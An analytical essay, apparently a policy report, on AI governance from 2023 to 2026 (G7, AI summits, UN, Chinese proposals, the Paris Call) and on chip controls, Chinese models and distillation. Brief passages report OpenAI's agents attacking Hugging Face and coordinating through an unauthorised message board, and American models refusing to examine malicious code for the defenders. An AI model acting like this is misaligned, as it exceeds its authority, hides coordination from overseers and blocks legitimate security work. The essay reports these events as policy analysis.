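By the June 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, the G7 leaders' emphasis had moved to growth. In their statement, *AI for Prosperity*, they promised to speed up the use of AI in government and small businesses. In the part on energy, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they also promised to make data centres more efficient and to use AI to strengthen energy supplies. The leaders still devoted 2,157 words to digital matters in 2025, more than at any earlier summit, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7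 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*.

### One paragraph at Évian

The next G7 summit took place at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Diplomacy Beyond lists declarations on partnerships, migrant smuggling and drug trafficking, and calls for action on cancer and Ebola. The leaders addressed frontier AI in one paragraph of an economic statement, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to talk with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies about the opportunities and risks of AI, including those in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process, safety tests or loss of human control.

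Bitter (2026) gives a more generous account in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reporting that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data and to develop "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words do not appear in the economic statement, so if the leaders did agree to this, they left it out of their instructions to officials on frontier AI.

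The G7's digital ministers continued to support the Hiroshima Process in a declaration published on 29 May (G7, 2026). They praised the revised questionnaire and welcomed the growing number of companies that answer it. But they wrote of "secure" AI and used the word "safety" only when discussing children online. They named risks from design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not the risk that developers might lose control of an AI system.

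The main dispute at Évian was over access to American models. Three days before the summit, Washington issued an order that shut all foreigners, including allies, out of Anthropic's two most advanced models. Mark Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, described already growing tensions among the allies over AI. The order made the allies' dependence on American models obvious. Kelvin Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

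On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, G7 leaders had met business leaders in a formal session only once before, with internet companies in 2011. The hosts also invited the heads of smaller AI companies from the other G7 countries. Bitter sees this as a sign that no member wanted to depend on the United States.

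The techpartner.news article *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models so they could build better cyber defences against rivals such as China. Allies would thus regain access by joining the American side of the race. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes this as a shift from the broad principles of Hiroshima to the question of who may use the most powerful models.

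At the close of the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for stronger international regulation, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. The AI companies had also come saying that frontier AI needs global rules, Li (2026) reports in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*. The leaders' economic statement included no such rules.

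### From safety to impact

The AI summits have no permanent members, so each host chooses the guests and the subject. The first four show how much both changed.

| Summit | Official name | Who signed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies, one of them Chinese | Companies will set limits on acceptable risk |
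| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or UK | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China | Spread the benefits of AI more widely |

At Bletchley, American and Chinese officials signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only two weeks earlier. But British ministers limited China's role. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

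The companies made their most demanding promise at Seoul. Each would set and publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Nobody could penalise a company that broke the promise. Zhipu, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai, joined American companies in making it, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

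In Paris, Vice President JD Vance rejected the premise of the earlier meetings. He told the other governments he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He promised that American AI would remain the best in the world, warned Europeans that too much regulation could kill the industry, and advised countries against tying themselves to authoritarian suppliers. The speech was a clear example of the race framing, though he aimed much of his criticism at European law.

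The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain refused too, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text did not explain clearly enough how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with national security. Some people suspected that Britain also wanted to please Washington. The text France had offered them was mostly about access, jobs and the environment, so the refusals do not show that the two governments rejected a strong safety agreement.

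The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which included voluntary plans for sharing useful AI applications and safety tools. Kratsios, by then Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He was evidently willing to endorse a text on AI alongside China, as long as it gave no international body any authority.

Governments also renamed their AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The international network of such institutes later dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes still test models for dangerous capabilities, so their work has changed less than the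 new names suggest.

### The United Nations

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, with the United States among more than 140 sponsors. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI. That December the United States called a Security Council meeting on AI, where the British diplomat James Kariuki praised American leadership on the subject in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

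Governments had meanwhile agreed, in the Global Digital Compact, to create two new UN bodies. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which Just Security's *Artificial intelligence at 2024 United Nations* (2024) describes as a non-binding agreement with 56 actions. The General Assembly set up both bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies and researchers meet. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Min (2025), in *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms*, compares the Dialogue to the annual UN climate conference.

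The United States opposed even these modest bodies. In a September 2025 speech, Kratsios told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no.

In September 2026 the panel published a useful, detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, including how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Dialogue has a harder task. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them. António Guterres, the secretary-general and one of the UN's strongest advocates of AI rules, is also stepping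 down soon. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the choice of his successor is critical.

AI had become one of the UN's main subjects by September 2026, when 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI in his speech and said the United States would keep racing to lead.

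The next day, 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the outside speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, systems for verifying commitments, and worldwide testing standards.

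Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that he saw no justification for a pause. Russia took a similar position. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("The Security Council Discusses AI Development and Security Risks"; 尚 and 谭, 2026) quotes Russia's deputy ambassador as saying that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus. Russia is not a serious contender in frontier AI, so its position shows that a government can oppose international oversight without hoping to win the race.

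### What China proposes

China presents itself as the supporter of universal rules. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "exclusive groups" in AI and supported discussion within the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Three days earlier the White House had published *Winning the Race*, which listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its aims.

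The offer appeals to governments that have little AI of their own. It also serves China's interests, because a body in Shanghai could help Chinese companies win customers and give China more say over technical standards. Supporting oversight in principle is also easier than accepting inspectors. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. However, China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, which included plans to work on common risk thresholds. At the September Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.

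Chinese companies have been less visible than their government at the UN. In the Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, Zhang Weilan (2026) expected the two companies to brief the council. Xinhua's reports on the meeting, where diplomats discussed how to control frontier AI, name four outside speakers, including three Western chief executives but nobody from a Chinese company.

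### Going ahead without Washington

Some governments have begun to write agreements that the United States is unlikely to join. On the eve of the Security Council meeting, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to set standards, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

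Macron followed this up in November with a new declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the leaders' call, the Hiroshima Process and the companies' promises at Seoul as groundwork. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the results that are safe to share, and work on sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training. Unlike the G7's digital ministers in May, the signatories named misalignment and loss of control as dangers.

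The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of America's most important AI companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

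The text is weaker than the leaders' call for mandatory tests. Developers promised only to support outside evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They also agreed to obey national authorities' safety standards, but this adds little in countries that have no such standards. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. At Seoul, the companies had at least promised to set their own limits.

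### Would the forums have weakened anyway?

Belief in a race has not always prevented agreement. The Biden administration was trying to hold back Chinese AI when it signed a declaration with China at Bletchley, and again when it won Chinese support for its UN resolution. But these friendlier years show only that rivals can agree on statements, because neither text required the United States to do anything difficult and no American government of either party has accepted an international limit on frontier AI.

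The sharpest change came when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration objects to many kinds of international cooperation unrelated to the AI race. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. According to Focus 2030, American influence led the G7 to drop references to climate change and gender equality from its texts at Évian. An administration with these views would probably have opposed a UN panel on AI even if China had no AI companies. Still, Trump and Vance repeatedly cited the race when explaining their policy, and it gave them a more respectable reason than dislike of the UN.

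Rivalry also seems to push the United States towards small groups of allies and away from bodies that include China. In 2020 it led Trump's officials to join a partnership of mostly democratic countries, and in 2026 it gave the G7 a reason to discuss sharing American models. Leaving China out is a worse problem for safety than for trade, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm countries that had agreed on standards among themselves.

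Differences in domestic law explain why these agreements were weak from the start. The EU passed a binding AI law in 2024, Japan prefers voluntary guidance, and the US Congress has passed no general AI law. The G7 could publish the Hiroshima code in 2023 because it let each government apply the code in its own way. But these differences already existed in 2023, so they cannot explain why the United States became more hostile two years later.

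Developing countries' priorities better explain the change of subject. Safety dominated at Bletchley, where 28 countries signed the declaration. A meeting that includes most of the world will spend more time on electricity, skills and access to computers, since many governments worry more about getting too little AI than about losing control of it. India chose the theme of impact for its own reasons, and the large number of sponsors for China's resolution on capacity shows how widely governments share the worry about getting too little. A forum can take up access without dropping safety, but leaders have only a day or two to spend on both.

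The State Department opposes part of this agenda too. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, attacks the UN for encouraging every country to build its own computers, data and models. He thinks countries that copy what already exists will stay a generation behind. This is reasonable economic advice for many small countries, but the essay appeared 11 days after Washington showed what can happen to countries that rely on American models.

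Companies have always preferred voluntary promises, and the Paris Call is probably so carefully qualified because companies had to sign it. By the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the Security Council for common standards, and the American government was refusing. Industry pressure can explain why the existing agreements are so mild, but it does not explain well why Washington refused to go as far as some of its own leading companies wanted.

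That refusal is the best evidence for the critics. The companies asked for testing and incident reporting, which need not slow anyone down much, and Kratsios responded by warning against global governance and a pause. His government later accepted outside auditors at home, so it was willing to accept some checks on American AI, but not to give other countries a say in them.

Countries in a race can still agree on common rules. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, points to the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1967 while both were still trying to reach the Moon. The treaty barred either country from claiming the Moon as territory and banned nuclear weapons in orbit. It limited what the winner could take, but did not slow either side down. Governments have spent most of their effort on how developers should build and test AI, and much less on limiting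 what a country that gets far ahead may do to the others.

### Does a club of democracies help or harm?

Supporters of the G7's work think that a small group can write good rules quickly and then invite others to adopt them. One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. China joined in 2007, and the task force's standards now apply almost everywhere. The OECD published AI principles in 2019, and within weeks the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The Hiroshima Process also has a Friends Group of countries outside the G7, and the G7's digital ministers report that more developing countries are joining it.

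The G7 lacks the leverage over Chinese AI companies that it had over countries that ignored the money-laundering task force. Banks in those countries risked losing business with banks in New York and London, so even unwilling governments had a strong reason to comply. Chinese AI companies already have a huge market at home and offer their models free to users abroad. The OECD principles spread easily partly because they required little of governments.

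Critics think a club hardens the division it was supposed to overcome. Bitter notes that the framework taking shape at the G7 excludes China, which casts doubt on the framework's claim to universal legitimacy. China can point to such groups when it asks developing countries to support an organisation in Shanghai. If both sides then build their own institutions, each will have rules that the other had no part in writing.

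A published method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is also useful to a Chinese developer, and no country loses if a rival adopts it. A scheme that decides which countries may use the best models, however, is valuable to its members partly because it excludes others. The Hiroshima questionnaire is the first kind of measure, and the trusted partners scheme is the second. The G7 was discussing both within three weeks in 2026, but its leaders focused on access.

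The hosts of the next meetings could change the balance. The United States will chair the G7 in 2027, so an ambitious safety text there is unlikely. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year. Agreement would be harder to reach there, but China would take part.

### Equivalent protections instead of identical rules

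Under one proposal, governments would not have to choose between a club's rules and a universal treaty. In July 2026 the Bennett School at Cambridge published an essay by its AI and geopolitics researcher, Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*. The essay recommends "functional equivalence", meaning that a government would ask whether another country's AI rules protect people as well as its own do, instead of whether the two sets of rules match. If the protection is equal, each country could accept the other's safeguards.

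Turbov's evidence is a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The researchers found similar priorities across the institutions, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, and AI for health and climate, although they had expected a split along geopolitical lines. Turbov thinks this agreement will last because it comes from shared problems rather than a negotiated bargain that a new government can abandon.

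Transparency is the main example. APEC, a group of Pacific economies, wants human officials to keep the final say over decisions made with AI. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on common principles. Turbov argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct a decision.

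The four approaches share a purpose, but a government would have to check case by case whether they protect people equally well. A letter telling a woman that software rejected her loan application does not give her a way to appeal, and an official with the final say may never hear her side. Similar wording in policy documents is also weak evidence of similar protection, since governments often promise things they do not enforce.

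Experience with personal data shows that countries can use equivalence without writing identical laws, but still face disputes over trust and national security. The EU lets companies send data freely to countries whose protection it considers essentially equivalent to its own. Japan and Britain have qualified. But the EU's highest court struck down its arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

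The proposal fits frontier AI best where governments want to measure the same thing. If Britain's institute has tested a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, Japan could accept the result instead of repeating the test, and the shared evaluation methods in the Paris Call would make that easier. The United States and China would find it much harder to accept each other's assurances that their own models were safe. Governments would also need to agree on how much risk is too much before they could call two sets of safeguards equivalent, and the signatories in Paris left that question out.

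## How far has AI development split into national blocs?

Rivalry can divide AI technology as well as the forums. Fragmentation means splitting AI supply chains, models, research and rules into national or bloc systems that do not work together. By late 2026, chips were heavily fragmented and models much less so. American companies used Chinese models every day, but Chinese companies were finding it harder to buy or even rent the best American chips.

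The economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, expects this lopsided pattern to continue. National firewalls and data laws split the internet at the surface, but it kept a common base because a network is worth more when it reaches more people. In AI, the base itself is splitting. A government can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

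### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Other rules restrict chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need.

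Nvidia responded by designing chips just within the limits. The first rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the result in China as the H800. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the US government blocked them. Nvidia then sold them the H20. Huawei broke the rules, using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits.

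American policy has also wavered. In August 2025, Washington let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell weaker chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue (University of Technology Sydney, 2025). Beijing alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip might contain a back door for tracking it or switching it off, which Nvidia denied. After Trump decided that December to allow H200 sales to China, the think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the new rule could let China buy up to 850,000 of those chips, though Chinese buyers now tend to avoid American chips.

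China has received about a seventh as much new AI computing power as the United States since 2022. American companies also spend far more, so export controls probably explain only part of the difference. China will still find the controls hard to escape. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) report that it is probably 5 to 10 years from making its own advanced chip-design software or the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They add that the chip industry depends on China in other ways, which limits how far the United States can exclude China from it.

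### Renting what you cannot buy

A Chinese company that can't import the best chips can rent time on them in another country. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the controls, and it took effect on the 19th.

Anyone supplying advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that limit, compared with the 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans for a single site. The rule counts connected data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across them. Those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

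The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Because of the risk that chips will end up in China, companies now need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. A Malaysian firm may therefore have to wait for a licence to be granted before it can buy chips that an American competitor can install nearby without one.

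It is too early to measure the rule's effects. If BIS can enforce it, computing services will split almost as sharply as chips, and Chinese companies will have to train their largest models mainly on Chinese hardware or on American chips they already own. Enforcement will depend on what suppliers know about their customers' customers, and a Chinese company could try to hide behind shell companies, as Huawei did when it bought the dies.

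The same rule removed model weights from the list of technologies that BIS controls. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the change. The US has thus tightened its controls on hardware while dropping its standing control on weights, which broadly fits García-Herrero's argument. It can still block foreign access to closed models, as it did with Anthropic's best models in June. García-Herrero thinks such cut-offs are also only partly effective, because similar capabilities soon appear in models that anyone can download.

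### Chinese models in American companies

*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 17 July at China's main AI conference. The model rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks, although British and American testers found it well behind in hacking. Investors sold American and South Korean chip shares, as they had after DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025, because a company with limited access to the best chips had again come close to the leaders.

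American businesses were already using Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, also uses Chinese models.

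These examples come from a joint report that the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance. The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying its equipment, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

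The comparison with phone networks is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but that is a much smaller nuisance than rebuilding a phone network. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models without paying the Chinese developers or signing contracts with them, and Beijing could not switch off a copy on an American server by issuing an order. A company could still lose access to the next version. The chairmen say some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

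In one respect, though, models are worse than phone equipment, because a company can adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product whose buyers don't know where it came from. The chairmen also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China. But running it there does not remove a weakness that someone has trained into it.

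Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and that they want an American open-weight industry. Such an industry might reduce the use of Chinese models without a ban, since customers chose those models for price and quality, but someone would have to pay to develop models that are then given away.

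### The dispute over distillation

The chairmen claim that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

Four days after Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and threatened to sanction developers that had relied on theft. The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable without being caught. The House report describes developers using false accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

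Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls this industrial-scale fraud and wants the United States to sanction the companies responsible. But he does not object to distillation itself, and he accepts much of the argument in its defence. Every AI company distils models, including American companies that train small models on their own larger ones. A ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Distillation also explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington think. DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and Moonshot developed its own method for making many AI agents work together. Fedasiuk concludes that ending the fraud would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

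Buterin finds the phrase "distillation attacks" hard to take seriously and would presumably object to the sanctions too. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a technique can be legitimate even when someone lies to get access to the data. Watermarks might show that a Chinese model had learned from American models' answers, but they would not prove that its developer had opened false accounts, because the developer could have collected answers that people had posted online. Records of who opened the accounts and what they asked would be better evidence.

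García-Herrero thinks distillation leaves almost no trace, which would make sanctions hard to apply. If Bessent's watermarks are reliable, she is too pessimistic about enforcement. Either way, distillation links the American and Chinese industries, since a Chinese model trained on Fable's outputs is partly a product of American research.

### What China wants to keep at home

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies of its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that some would be banned from export and others restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains how the draft treats the different ways in which Chinese AI reaches foreigners:

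| What a foreigner gets | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | No controls |
| Other open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| A model containing restricted technology, installed on servers abroad | Controls apply |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Ban |

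Because public technology is exempt, the controls would not cover Qwen models that Airbnb has already downloaded. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

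So far, the draft seems to control access rather than block it, but Beijing could tighten the limits. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The consultancy Trivium China noted at the time that Beijing was moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models abroad just as Washington was moving to restrict their spread in the United States.

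This qualifies García-Herrero's argument. Published weights spread beyond anyone's control, but a government can stop companies from publishing new ones. Models have stayed largely undivided because Chinese companies chose to give them away and Beijing allowed it. If both governments stopped allowing such releases, foreigners would keep the old models, which would fall further behind every month.

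### Research and rules

AI researchers are concentrated in the United States and China but have not split into two camps. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three-quarters worked for employers in the United States or China, and publishing at the same conference let researchers in each country read the other's papers. The leading American companies keep many of their best methods secret from one another as well as from China.

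Rules differ by country more than by bloc. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* reports that in July 2026 China introduced measures on AI ethics, AI agents and AI that imitates people. China is also considering a general AI law, though The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it has published no official draft. The EU already has a general law and the United States does not, so these two allies disagree about whether to regulate AI models even though they cooperate on chips.

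Two rival groupings are forming. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. García-Herrero does not regard either as a settled bloc yet, but Washington has reportedly warned partners that they can't belong to both. Chinese state media accuse the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain".

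### Countries with little say

Most governments lead neither group. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Aditya Vashistha (2026) argues that people outside the United States and China have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed, even as schools and hospitals everywhere adopt it. Companies and officials abroad decide which languages a model supports and whose values it reflects. Countries other than the two leaders have more than three-quarters of the world's people but received only 18 percent of the new AI computing power that Epoch AI counted between 2022 and June 2026.

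These figures show that AI is concentrated, but not that rivalry caused the concentration. America and China could own just as much of the world's computing power if they were friendly, and might find it easier to set terms together. Rivalry at least lets other countries play two suppliers off against each other, as long as they remain free to deal with both. The reported warning about joint membership threatens that freedom.

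Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence on other countries by building sovereign AI, but hardware is the obstacle. Geographical calls European sovereignty an illusion because the EU can build data centres and write software but cannot make the most advanced chips, despite projects such as France's €109 billion investment plan. The EU still has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that every maker of leading chips needs. Building frontier models is not much easier, and Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (2026) considers state-backed attempts to catch up doomed.

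Other researchers consider goals short of complete sovereignty. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) uses the examples of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on either power. Bruegel's *Stack battles* suggests that Europe could build on open-source models and specialise in fields such as cars and climate modelling, but leaves open whether this would bring real sovereignty or only less dependence. Less dependence may be enough for many purposes. For example, a hospital that can run an older model on its own computers can keep its records system working if the US government cuts off access to newer ones.

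Middle powers could also pool their efforts, as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged. Alex Pentland's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes countries that want specialised AI for trade, banking and public services more than frontier models. Its main examples are the trade deal that the EU and India reached in January and India's Citizen Stack, a set of public digital tools for identity, payments and documents that a dozen countries have reportedly signed up for. Both could help AI services work across borders, but neither supplies chips or trains a frontier model. An alliance built on them would therefore influence how its members use AI more than how the leading companies develop it.

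### Does separation make AI safer?

Separate systems make it harder to learn from failures. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race they lead would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. The paper gives this as a reason for democracies to win, but the same risk is also a reason not to isolate China, because foreigners who stop using Chinese models or talking to their developers are less likely to hear when something goes wrong.

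AI failures cross borders easily. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Investigators in such a case would want help from the developers, even if the developers were in another bloc.

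Separation also wastes effort, since each side has to find the same flaws and develop its own tests. The results may be hard to compare, as they were when DeepSeek and the US government each tested V4 Pro. If each government trusts only its own tests, neither can easily reassure the other that a model is safe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the rivalry has already delayed an international framework for safe AI.

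Separation into national blocs may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A country with fewer chips takes longer to train a powerful model and can run fewer copies of it. But the delay can be short. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, which was already on a US trade blacklist, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release. The House committees say that anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

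Five months is still useful if defenders use it to repair software. The chip controls may have provided some of that time, though nobody knows how much sooner Z.ai would have reached the same point without them. A Chinese decision to stop publishing the most dangerous models could do more, because it would keep the weights from criminals as well as foreign governments.

But it would also take tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried American models, which refused to examine the malicious code. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* recounts that Hugging Face finished its investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. An American open-weight model could have done the same job if it had been good enough, so this is a stronger argument for open models than for Chinese ones.

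Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency and open networks, considers concentrated power more dangerous than the criminals who benefit from open technology. Splitting AI into national blocs can limit that power, because no single government can cut the whole world off from AI when there are two independent suppliers. But this protects a country only if it can switch between them. If every country had to choose one bloc, Washington or Beijing could cut off its own customers with less fear of losing them to the other. Chinese citizens would also face just as much surveillance if Americans used different software.

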